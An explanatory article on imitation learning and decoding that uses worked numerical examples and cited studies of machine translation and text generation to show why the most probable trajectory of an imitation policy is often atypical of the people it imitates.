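# Most probable and typical behaviour in agents trained to imitate people

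## Imitation policies, decoding and what "representative" means

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of someone else acting. It suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily reduce to rules or a score, such as driving a car or tying a surgical knot. One early success was ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University in which a small neural network learned to steer a vehicle from images. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the field from ALVINN through helicopter aerobatics to AlphaGo, a program that started from a network trained on human play and beat a human master at Go.

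A demonstrator is a person whose recorded behaviour the agent learns to imitate. A trajectory is a complete sequence of observations and actions, such as one game, one drive or one conversation with a customer. Training on many trajectories produces an imitation policy, a model that gives a probability to each action the agent could take next.

Decoding is the separate step that turns a policy's probabilities into an action, and it determines much of the agent's observable behaviour. Two agents with identical policies can behave quite differently if they use different decoding rules. Always choosing the most probable action often fails to make an agent behave as people do, although a builder might reasonably assume that the most probable behaviour is the most human. The reasons start with how the policy learns.

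### From records to probabilities

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did at each recorded moment from what the demonstrator had observed. The usual measure of error is the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the action taken. Minimising this loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable.

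Suppose 100 people face the same situation, and 60 take action A while 40 take action B. If a policy gives A probability q and B probability 1 − q, the total log-probability of these choices is 60 ln q + 40 ln(1 − q). The total is highest at q = 0.6, where it is about −67. It falls to about −185 at q = 0.99, and to minus infinity at q = 1, where the policy gives zero probability to what 40 people did. The best-fitting policy therefore reproduces the 60/40 split rather than always choosing the more common action.

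The same holds for whole runs. Osa and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory, for observations x and actions a, as

p(trajectory) = p(x₀) × the product over all steps t of π(aₜ | xₜ) × p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ)

where π is the policy and the other factors belong to the environment. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not depend on the policy. So a policy that fits the actions one at a time also fits the trajectories. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, make this exact. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of the gap between two distributions, here running from 0 to 2) between the learned and the true distribution of trajectories is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n, for N candidate policies and n recorded trajectories. With a million candidates, 10,000 trajectories and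 δ = 0.01, that comes to about 0.004. The demonstrator may act at random and may be far from optimal; the bound still holds. It does need the true policy to be among the candidates, which nobody can check for a crowd of real people.

Language models learn with the same loss, but they predict tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of actions. This is why much of what researchers know about decoding comes from work on text.

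*Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulated claw-machine game to show that a policy trained on squared error learns the average of the recorded actions. If some demonstrators grab the toy on the left and others the toy on the right, the average can land on the empty space between them.

### From probabilities to actions

A language model outputs a probability distribution over possible next words, and choosing a word from it is a separate decision with its own aims. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against saying that a model predicts the next best word. Five terms cover most of a builder's options for making that choice.

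Plain sampling, also called ancestral sampling, draws each action at random with the probability the policy gives it. Drawing one action at a time this way produces an exact sample from the policy's distribution over whole trajectories, because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Plain sampling is the only common decoding rule with this property.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable action at every step. Beam search is an approximate search for the most probable whole sequence, the mode. At each step it extends every partial sequence it has kept by one action, then keeps the few most probable results. With a beam width of one, it is the same as greedy decoding.

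Sampling at temperature T replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. A split of 0.6 to 0.4 becomes 0.69 to 0.31 at T = 1/2 and 0.55 to 0.45 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Conditioning changes the probabilities before any of these methods is applied, by giving the policy extra information such as a skill level, a goal or a persona. Suppose the 100 people above were 50 novices, 5 of whom took B, and 50 experts, 35 of whom took B. Greedy decoding on the pooled policy takes A. Conditioning on expert skill raises the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.7, so greedy decoding takes B. Temperature cannot do this, because it adjusts the pooled probabilities without distinguishing novices from experts.

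Plain sampling reproduces the policy faithfully, including its errors, and a policy trained by maximum likelihood tends to give a little probability to actions no demonstrator would take. If that probability is 3 per cent per step, Aboulalaâ's figure for text, a run of 500 steps is practically certain to contain at least one such action, and all later steps build on it. Truncation addresses this by removing some options before sampling. This makes the behaviour a little less faithful to the policy but may make it more faithful to the people.

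*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the loop that agents built on language models run. The model and decoder produce a string of tokens, software parses the string into an action such as a database query or a refund, the environment returns a result, and the loop starts again. One differently drawn token can lead a customer-support agent to escalate a case in one run and check the account in another. Some builders choose greedy decoding simply to make runs repeatable, but plain sampling from a fixed random seed is also repeatable if the model, inputs and numerical environment are held fixed, and it is still a draw from the policy.

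### Greedy decoding is not the most probable run

Greedy decoding and the search for the mode sound like the same idea. They can disagree at the very first step.

Suppose action A has probability 0.6 and action B has probability 0.4. Ten equally likely continuations follow A, so each complete trajectory through A has probability 0.06. Only one continuation follows B, so the trajectory through B has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses A because it is the more probable first action, even though the most probable trajectory starts with B. A beam search that keeps two candidates retains both A and B after the first step, compares the complete trajectories, and returns the one through B.

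The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a longer example from machine translation. Greedy search produces a four-token sequence with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048, but a sequence with a less probable token at the second step has a higher overall probability.

Lowering the temperature does not close the gap. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compares it with sampling from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete sequence to a power and then renormalises. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of the futures that follow each action and then raises the total to a power, whereas the power distribution raises the probability of each future to the power before adding. With a power of 2, which corresponds to T = 1/2, low-temperature sampling weighs A against B as 0.6² to 0.4², or 0.36 to 0.16, and so favours A. The power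 distribution weighs them as 10 × 0.06² to 0.4², or 0.036 to 0.16, and so favours B.

| Rule | Chance of starting with A | Chance of starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Temperature 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 |
| Power distribution, power 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Beam search, two candidates | 0 | 1 |

So a builder who lowers the temperature to approach the most probable run gets the greedy run instead. The power distribution does approach the mode, but it is hard to sample from. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that existing approximate samplers fail to match their target distribution with realistic amounts of compute.

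The example could arise in customer support. A could be "give the refund", which a worker can word in ten ways, and B could be "escalate", for which the company has one fixed sentence. Most of the workers gave the refund, but a search for the most probable text returns the escalation because the refund's probability is spread over its wordings. The greedy run gives the refund, as most workers did, but only 6 workers in 100 produced that complete run. Repeating either run for every customer would not reproduce the workers' behaviour. Only plain sampling gives the refund 60 times in 100, as the workers did.

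### Three things an agent can represent

A "representative" agent matches the demonstrators in a specified respect, which must be specified because an agent can match them in one respect but not another. The three relevant respects here are how often people take each individual action, what their whole runs look like, and how people differ from each other.

If 100 cyclists ride a path with ten obstacles, and fifty always pass on the left and fifty always on the right, a policy that sees only the obstacle ahead learns a probability of 0.5 for each side. Plain sampling from this policy matches the frequency of single actions but not the cyclists' whole runs. Every cyclist kept to one side for all ten obstacles, while the agent does so in one run out of 512 on average and switches sides in the rest. Osa and colleagues make the general point that matching the distribution of actions in each state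 describes only short-term behaviour and can leave long-term behaviour mismatched.

If the policy can now see its own earlier moves, it picks a side at random at the first obstacle and keeps to it, and its runs match the cyclists' runs. But if the same agent rides every day for a month, with its memory cleared each night, it will switch sides from one day to the next, which none of the cyclists did. A hundred copies of it would all choose at random each day, whereas each cyclist habitually passed on one side. Plain sampling was right throughout, and the mismatch arose because the agent had no fixed identity to condition on. Greedy decoding would have been worse at reproducing the population's mix of habits, since every copy would always pass on the same side.

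Imitation methods can easily lose the variety across people because they rarely account for more than one person. Osa and colleagues note that many of these methods implicitly assume a single expert. Such methods treat data pooled from thousands of players or drivers as if one changeable person had produced it. Evaluation can also fail to detect the loss. Pearce and colleagues compare their agents with humans on outcomes, such as game scores and completed tasks, and on the distribution of states or actions, which reveals more than a score alone. But a population of identical agents could do well on both measures if each agent mixed people's habits in the right proportions.

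### When the aim is to perform well

Many people who train imitators want a good agent rather than a representative one. Foster and colleagues, for instance, measure success by the gap in reward between the learner and the demonstrator, and two agents can earn the same reward by behaving very differently.

The two aims can require different decoding methods even in the 60–40 example. If we score an agent by how often its action matches that of a randomly chosen person, greedy decoding is right 60 per cent of the time. Plain sampling is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time, although it reproduces the 60–40 split. The less representative agent therefore scores higher on a benchmark of prediction accuracy.

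In language tasks, there are strong incentives to depart from plain sampling. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, distinguish methods that maximise a score from methods that sample from a distribution. They report tests on Llama 2 models in which beam search did well at tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output. Karan and Du approximated the power distribution on mathematics, coding and science questions, and brought untuned models close to the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning, in some cases above it. Higher accuracy improves a model meant to solve mathematics problems, but it makes a simulated student worse if the student's mistakes are supposed to resemble those of real students.

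Sometimes, however, performing well requires variety. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the toy case of a travel agent whose clients each want restaurant features in certain proportions, and who leave once the evidence favours some other set of proportions by 100 to 1. If a client wants vegetarian options on two nights out of three, greedy decoding would recommend them every night. Each recommendation would multiply the evidence for "always" over "two in three" by 1.5, so the ratio would pass 100 after twelve recommendations and the client would leave, even though the policy had the proportions exactly right.

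The distinction bears on a common AI safety argument for imitators, which is that an agent that copies people should do roughly what people would do, and so should not bring about outcomes that people would almost never bring about. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this. Their imitator assigns each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, samples from those probabilities, and defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability under the imitator has an upper bound. But the guarantee applies to an agent that samples. Suppose a clerk asks a supervisor before 30 per cent of large payments, chosen at random. The chance that the clerk makes twenty such payments without asking once is 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. An imitator that has learned the clerk's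 probabilities perfectly but samples at temperature 1/2 does so about 3 per cent of the time, some forty times as often, and under greedy decoding it never asks.

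## Calculating whether the most probable trajectory is typical

A coin that lands on heads three times in four works like a very simple policy. Its most probable sequence of 16 tosses is 16 heads, because heads is the more probable result on every toss, but that sequence occurs in only about 1 in 100 attempts. Any particular sequence with 12 heads and 4 tails is 1/81 as probable, but there are 1,820 such sequences, and together they account for 22.5 per cent of attempts.

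| Heads in 16 tosses | Probability of one such sequence | Number of sequences | Probability of this many heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.0% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 0.33% | 16 | 5.3% |
| 14 | 0.11% | 120 | 13.4% |
| 13 | 0.037% | 560 | 20.8% |
| 12 | 0.012% | 1,820 | 22.5% |
| 11 | 0.0041% | 4,368 | 18.0% |
| 10 | 0.0014% | 8,008 | 11.0% |

Each extra tail divides the probability of a single sequence by three. It also more than triples the number of sequences until the number of heads drops to 12, so the total probability of getting that number of heads rises until then and falls afterwards.

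The contrast is greater with more tosses. A case study from the developers of Stan, a programming language for statistics, uses the example of 100 attempts at a task with an 80 per cent success rate. A sequence of 100 successes is about 10¹² times as probable as any particular sequence with 80 successes, but none of a million simulated sequences had more than 96 successes.

### Surprisal, entropy and the typical set

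The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, in bits. For the coin, heads has a surprisal of 0.415 bits and tails 2 bits. The surprisal of a whole sequence y of T steps is the sum of the surprisals of its steps, each given the steps before it:

−log₂ p(y) = the sum over all steps t of −log₂ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution:

H = the sum over all outcomes x of p(x) × (−log₂ p(x))

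For one toss this gives 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. An agent's actions usually depend on its earlier actions, so we need to measure entropy over whole sequences. The entropy rate is the limit of H(Y₁, …, Y_T)/T as T grows, where H(Y₁, …, Y_T) is the entropy of the distribution over sequences of length T. The coin's tosses are independent, so its entropy rate is also 0.811 bits per toss.

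Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, define the typical set for length T and tolerance ε as every sequence whose surprisal per step is within ε of the entropy rate:

| −(1/T) log₂ p(y) − entropy rate | < ε

A sequence with 12 heads in 16 tosses has a surprisal of exactly 0.811 bits per toss, so it belongs to the typical set however small ε is. Sixteen heads has 0.415 bits per toss, about half the entropy rate, and falls outside unless the tolerance is very generous. Its surprisal is too low. (The same paper's better-known idea, local typicality, applies the comparison at every step instead of to the average.)

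The definition rests on a theorem called the asymptotic equipartition property, which holds for stationary, ergodic processes with finitely many possible outcomes at each step. A process is stationary if the probabilities of the next outcome depend on what has happened and not on the position in the sequence. It is ergodic if, roughly, one sufficiently long run reveals the statistics of the whole process. Under these conditions, the surprisal per step of a randomly drawn sequence converges to the entropy rate as the sequence gets longer. For any ε and a large enough T, the typical set then holds more than 1 − ε of the total probability. It has roughly 2 to the power (T × entropy rate) members, each with a probability of roughly 1 divided by that number, which is why the property is called "equipartition".

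For independent steps, the theorem is the law of large numbers applied to surprisal. The surprisal of a toss is a random number, 0.415 three times in four and 2 otherwise, and its expected value is the entropy by definition. The average surprisal over many tosses is therefore usually close to the entropy. Every toss in the all-heads sequence has the smaller surprisal, so its average stays at 0.415 however long the sequence gets. This is consistent with the law, which implies only that such sequences become rare as the number of tosses grows.

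### A clerk who checks forms

Suppose a clerk checks each form with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and an imitation policy has learned this perfectly. Over 100 forms, the most probable trajectory is to check every one. Greedy decoding produces the same trajectory, because checking is always the more probable action.

The clerk almost never gets through a batch of 100 forms without skipping one. The probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 0.00003, or one batch in 38,000. The average batch has 10 skipped forms, and 94 per cent of batches have between 5 and 15. A company that used the mode to forecast how many errors get past the clerk would forecast none.

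A check has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and a skip has 3.322 bits, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per form.

| Forms skipped out of 100 | Surprisal per form (bits) | Share of batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.310 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.469 | 13.2% |
| 15 | 0.627 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 0.786 | 0.1% |

With a tolerance of 0.16 bits, the typical set consists of all batches with 5 to 15 skips. It contains only about one in four trillion of the possible sequences of checks and skips, but it holds 94 per cent of the probability. The most probable sequence, checking everything, is outside the typical set, even though it is 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular batch with ten skips.

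The mode is more of an outlier in longer runs. The gap between its surprisal per form and the entropy is always 0.317 bits, but the standard deviation of surprisal per form shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of forms. The mode's surprisal is therefore 3.3 standard deviations below the average at 100 forms and 10.5 below at 1,000. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the typical set holds 76 per cent of the probability at 100 forms and 99.9 per cent at 1,000.

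Continuous actions behave in a similar way. Suppose a driver's steering differs from a smooth line by a small random amount at each of 100 moments, with each amount drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The probability density is highest when every deviation is zero. But if we treat the 100 deviations as coordinates, more than 99 per cent of drives are between 8 and 12 units from that point, and practically none are close to it.

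### When the mode is an ordinary run

The mode can still be typical in some tasks. If the clerk checks each form with probability 0.999, a batch of 100 has no skips, and so matches the mode, 90 per cent of the time. At 0.9, the clerk gets through six forms without a skip slightly more than half the time. The expected number of departures from the most probable action is the number of steps times the chance of departing at each. While it stays below about one, the mode is a common run. Even a nearly deterministic clerk will exceed that limit if the run is long enough. At 0.999, the expected number of departures reaches ten after 10,000 forms, and a run without skips has a probability of only 0.00005.

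Language tasks show the same pattern. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared models that correct grammar with models that translate. They measured each task's uncertainty by the average number of edits between different people's answers to the same input, relative to the answers' length. People differed much more over translations than over corrections, and in both tasks they differed more on longer sentences. The grammar model's single most probable correction had 40 per cent of the total probability on average and was a good answer, unlike the most probable translation.

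Within a task, the model's 100 most probable outputs also held less of the total probability for sentences on which people's answers differed more. The rank correlation was −0.53 for English–German translation, and −0.51 and −0.23 on the two grammar tests. If a builder has several demonstrators' responses to the same situation, differences among them therefore give some warning, before any training, that the model's probability may be widely spread. This is a rough guide, because the correlation was weak on one of the grammar tests.

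The mode can also be typical when all outcomes are equally likely. Every sequence of fair coin tosses has a surprisal of exactly 1 bit per toss, which is also the entropy, so every sequence is typical and tied for most probable. This includes 100 heads in a row, which few people would call typical. Information theorists also use a stricter notion, strong typicality, which requires each outcome to occur about as often as its probability implies. A run of 100 heads does not meet this requirement. Surprisal measures only how probable a sequence is, so a run can have the right surprisal and still look nothing like what the demonstrators do.

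### Runs that end and situations that change

The theorem's conditions suit a clerk with an endless supply of identical forms. Most tasks an agent might imitate break them.

One complication is that runs end. Meister and colleagues point out that a language model with an end-of-text marker is not ergodic if nothing can follow the marker, since the process can never return to any other state. Ending also changes which run is most probable, because each further step multiplies the probability by a number below one. For example, if a support worker closes the conversation with probability 0.05 at each turn and otherwise sends one of ten equally likely messages, the average conversation has 19 messages. The most probable complete conversation has none, because closing at once has probability 0.05 and every other complete conversation is less probable.

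A builder can treat each complete conversation as a single outcome. Conversations drawn from the same policy are independent, so over thousands of them the average surprisal per conversation settles near the entropy of the distribution over whole conversations. This average describes the collection, but it does not make the surprisal of any one short conversation predictable.

Ergodicity also fails when the demonstrators differ from each other. Suppose half of a company's clerks check each form with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.81. The pooled rate is still 0.9, but the careful clerks have an entropy of 0.08 bits per form and the careless ones 0.70. The entropy rate of the whole pool is the average, 0.39, but typical runs fall into two separate groups, and no clerk's long-run rate is close to that average. Checking all 100 forms in a batch is also no longer unusual.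 Careful clerks do it 37 per cent of the time, so it happens in about 18 per cent of all batches. A policy that treats the pool as one clerk with a 0.9 chance of checking would do it in only 0.003 per cent of batches.

Situations also change within a run, which breaks stationarity. For example, a driver's choices become less predictable after leaving a motorway for a city centre. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a version of the equipartition property that does not need stationarity. Given everything that has happened so far in a run, the surprisal of the next token equals, on average, the entropy of the distribution it is drawn from. Over a long run, the positive and negative differences between the two largely cancel, so the surprisal per step approaches the average of the step entropies along that run. The proof needs every non-zero probability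 to stay above a fixed minimum, which holds in practice for language models.

This version also works for the mixed pool of clerks. If a policy is conditioned on its own earlier actions, those actions will soon provide strong evidence about which kind of clerk it is imitating. Its step entropies will then move toward 0.08 or 0.70 accordingly, and the benchmark will change with them.

Mudireddy and colleagues checked the result on text from the openly available language models GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In the runs they plot, the surprisal per token stayed within two standard deviations of the average step entropy. They also found passages with surprisal well below that average, which they call "over-typical". One was an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* that Llama had evidently memorised, giving each next word a probability of about 99 per cent. As with the batch with no skips, each step is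 highly probable, but a random draw from the model would still be expected to depart from the book after about 100 tokens.

Their result lets a builder check whether a candidate run is typical of a real policy. The builder adds up the surprisals of the run's actions, adds up the entropies of the policy's distributions at the same steps, and compares the totals. If the total surprisal is far below the total entropy, the run is more predictable than nearly anything the policy would produce by plain sampling.

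A close match does not prove that a run is common. Suppose an agent's first action has probability 0.01, and only one action is possible at every step after that. Over 100 steps, the first action adds only 0.07 bits of surprise per step, so the run passes with a tolerance of 0.1, even though only one run in 100 starts this way. Mudireddy and colleagues prove only that long sampled runs have matching totals, not that every run with matching totals is common.

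Matching totals are also evidence only about the policy, not about the people it imitates. The equality held in their experiments even when very long texts became repetitive and ungrammatical. Meister and colleagues make the same point about plain sampling, which almost by definition draws from the model's typical set but often produces text that readers find incoherent.

### The environment's part in the most probable trajectory

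An agent in a game or on a road chooses only some of what happens. A trajectory's probability is a product of the policy's probabilities for actions and the environment's probabilities for events, so a search for the most probable trajectory selects both the actions and the events that make this product largest.

If a driver passes 200 side roads, with a 2 per cent chance at each that a car pulls out, four cars will pull out on an average drive. In the most probable trajectory none do, although this happens on only 1.8 per cent of drives. A plan copied from that trajectory would include no braking for cars at side roads.

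The search can also choose the wrong action because the environment is easier to predict after that action. Suppose 70 per cent of drivers take the motorway, where traffic follows one of ten equally likely patterns, and 30 per cent take a back road that is always clear. Each complete motorway trajectory has probability 0.07, and the back-road trajectory has probability 0.3. The search picks the back road, even though most drivers take the motorway, only because motorway traffic varies.

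Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, propose this kind of search as an imitation method. Their Trajectory Transformer learns one distribution over states, actions and rewards, and they then use beam search to look for a probable continuation. They write that when the goal is to reproduce the distribution of trajectories in the data, "we can optimize directly for the probability of a trajectory". That doesn't follow, because optimising returns a single trajectory, which can be far from the distribution, as the example of the clerk shows.

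Their controller limits the damage by taking only the first action of the planned sequence, then searching again from what actually happened. If a car pulled out, the controller could detect it and brake. But it would still take the back road, because that choice comes first and replanning cannot undo it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this design with the Decision Transformer, which predicts only actions, so a search over its output cannot choose among future events.

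Luck causes a related problem when a model infers actions from success instead of maximising probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that this inference gives too much weight to rare good outcomes, as if the agent had some control over the environment. If V is the value of what might come next, the calculation uses the logarithm of the average of e^V instead of the average of V. For an action that leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise, the average value is −9.8, but the formula gives about 5.4. Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities at their true values and optimising only the policy, which restores the ordinary average. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes practical algorithms of this family in the same terms.

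Selecting recorded runs by their results has a similar effect. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling game with three actions, all equally common in the data. One action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Among the runs that earned 1, a third took this gamble. A policy trained to copy those runs therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the selection leaves out the runs where the gamble lost.

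In principle, an imitator can solve this problem by sampling its actions while the real environment supplies the events. In a simulation, the builder samples the events too, from the best available model of the environment. The run is then a draw from the full product of action and event probabilities, so it will include about as much bad luck as the demonstrators had.

### How detailed the description is

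Most people asked to predict 16 tosses of the biased coin would say "about 12 heads", which is correct as a prediction of the count. The *typicality addendum* (2020), a follow-up to a blog post on generative models, attributes the confusion to people thinking about the probabilities of counts, which ignore order, when the question is about ordered sequences. The most probable count, 12 heads, is typical, but the most probable sequence is 16 heads in a row, which is not.

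Physicists make a similar change of level when they predict the pressure of a gas without knowing its exact microscopic state. *Typicality, entropy and the generalization of statistical mechanics* (2024) explains that the typical microscopic states of a large system are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, but are enough to describe its large-scale behaviour.

A builder can use this by describing trajectories in terms of what matters for the task. The most probable number of skipped forms in the clerk's batch is ten, which is also the average. For the support worker from the previous section, the most probable outcome is giving the refund, whereas a search over exact wordings returned the escalation.

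The summary has to be short, though, or its most probable value will also be atypical. For example, a summary could record the number of skips in each of ten groups of ten forms. The most probable number for any group is one, so the most probable record has one skip in every group. Its total of ten is right, but the clerk skips forms this evenly in only one batch out of 13,000. Adding detail to a summary gradually turns it back into an exact sequence. A summary can also be too coarse, since the total is ten whether the clerk skipped forms throughout the day or skipped the last ten to leave early.

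A builder could therefore produce one ordinary batch by fixing the number of skips at ten and drawing their positions at random. Every batch made this way has the typical surprisal of 0.469 bits per form. Using this method every day would still misrepresent the clerk, because every batch would have exactly ten skips, while the clerk's daily count would usually vary between about 5 and 15.

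## What searching for the most probable sequence produces

Language models are the best-studied imitators. Their demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. Because a model gives an explicit probability to every sequence of words, researchers can search for its most probable output. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2019 to 2023 and comes from models far smaller than today's.

### Empty translations

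Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the exact mode of a neural machine translation (NMT) model for each of the 2,169 sentences in a standard English–German test set. They could not compare all the candidates, because there are more possible translations of 20 words or fewer than atoms in the observable universe. But adding a word to a partial translation can only lower its probability, so they could abandon any partial translation that was less probable than the best complete one found so far. They used beam search to find a good complete translation, then explored partial translations, applying this rule until none remained. The best complete translation they had found by then was the mode.

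For 51.8 per cent of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, meaning that the model ended the output before producing any words. The table shows the effect on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| Search method | Missed the mode | Empty outputs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
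| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Beam search worked well in practice because it usually failed to find the mode, the most probable translation. A beam of 100 candidates still missed the mode for 53.6 per cent of sentences, and the wide beams that came closer to it produced translations that were too short. Three other models, two of them with quite different architectures, also had empty modes for between 26 and 48 per cent of sentences. Empty modes were most common for long sentences, and above 40 tokens nearly every mode was empty.

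### Why quitting can be the most probable run

An agent can have the same problem. Suppose an agent that processes applications has a 0.05 probability of quitting at once and closing the application unread. Otherwise it takes nine steps, and at each step its most probable option has probability 0.7. The most probable way of doing the work then has probability 0.95 × 0.7⁹, or about 0.038. Quitting, at 0.05, is therefore the most probable trajectory, even though the agent does the work in 95 per cent of runs.

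The probability of doing the work is divided among many runs, just as the refund's probability was divided among its wordings. With eight steps instead of nine, the best working run would have probability 0.055 and would be the mode. With 20 steps, its probability would be 0.0008, and quitting would be the mode even if the agent quit only once in 1,000 runs. On longer tasks, therefore, a much smaller chance of quitting is enough to make the mode a run that does nothing, as happened with the long sentences.

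The example also shows how a more thorough search can produce worse behaviour. Suppose that at each of the nine steps the most probable option has one alternative, with probability 0.3. After three steps, seven partial runs are more probable than quitting. A beam search with up to seven candidates therefore drops quitting and returns the most probable working run. With eight candidates, quitting stays on the list while the working runs become less probable, and after the ninth step it is the most probable run left. An agent using this wider search therefore closes every case unread.

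### How often the search results occur

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how rare such outputs are under the model. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is the usual name for decoding that searches for the most probable sequence.) They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions, then drew 1,000 translations of each sentence by plain sampling.

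The empty translation appeared at least once for 3 to 33 per cent of test sentences, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, it appeared 1.2 times on average. So an output can score highest for half of all sentences and still have a chance of around one in 1,000, or less, of appearing in any one draw.

Beam search's outputs were often rare too. For German, the beam output appeared among the 1,000 samples for just under half of the test sentences. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had far less training data, it appeared for only 5 to 8 per cent. No other translation came up often instead. In three of the four Nepali and Sinhala translation directions, all 1,000 samples were different for about 85 per cent of test sentences.

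Eikema and Aziz also compared both kinds of output with human translations. The samples were mostly close to the human translations in length, word frequencies and word order, while beam outputs tended to be shorter and to match the training data less well. On this evidence, sampling is more representative, but its translations were of lower quality on average. On METEOR, another score out of 100 for similarity to a human translation, the average sample scored 22.4 on the test sentences and beam search scored 28.6.

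Some of that gap probably arises because comparing outputs with one person's answer favours a central output, as in the first section's prediction benchmark, and the rest would come from real mistakes.

### Repetition loops and the likelihood trap

When a model continues a text freely, without a source to stick to as in translation, searching for high probability tends to produce loops. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used the language model GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 continuations of web pages, each up to 200 tokens long. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

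| Source of text | Repetitive endings | Average surprisal per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 3.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 0.6 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 0.6 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 4.5 |

In one example, beam search with 32 candidates continued a news story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more candidates, the same model stopped without writing anything.

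The loops form because each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable. Holtzman and colleagues found this for nearly every phrase they tried, including random ones. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, another repeat is the most probable continuation, so greedy decoding keeps repeating it. Plain sampling can break the loop because at each step it has some chance of drawing a different word.

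The surprisal figures (converted here from the paper's perplexities) show that the searched text falls far outside the typical set, like the clerk's batch with no skipped forms. Human text also had lower surprisal than plain samples from the model, which suggests that the model gives too much probability to words people would not use. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling to remove those words. They also conjectured that human text is never maximally probable because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, a larger model trained the same way would not fix the problem with searching.

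In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) looked for the point at which higher probability begins to lower quality. They used a GPT-2 model of the same size and fixed every continuation at 30 tokens, so short outputs had no advantage. A group of 146 crowdworkers rated 100 continuations on a five-point scale. Average ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the paper calls the likelihood trap. After a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one at −14 mostly repeated the prompt.

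The exact turning point is specific to one model and one length, and each point on the curve averages only five continuations. It is more useful for a builder to know that all the continuations above the turning point together held less than 0.5 per cent of the model's probability, so plain sampling rarely produces one, whereas a good enough search always does.

Zhang and colleagues then sampled from the power distribution over whole sentences, excluding sentences with probabilities above the turning point. This performed worse than methods that adjust one token at a time. Excluding those sentences was therefore not enough to make whole-sequence probability a good guide to quality.

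### Is the model at fault?

Even a perfect model can have a bad mode. When there are very many good outputs, each has so little probability that a rare bad output can be more probable than any one of them. The other explanation for bad modes is that the model is wrong, and gives blanks and loops more probability than the demonstrators' behaviour justifies. Better training would fix a wrong model, but if the model is perfect, the builder would have to change the decoding instead.

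Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that a model's most probable output can be bad even if the model learns its training distribution exactly and very few of the training examples are bad. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a small share of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs, such as a blank, instead of a good abstract. The most probable output of a model that learns these proportions exactly will be bad if the share of bad examples exceeds about 8 in 10³⁰. For a simple sentence with 20 good translations, the share would have to exceed one third.

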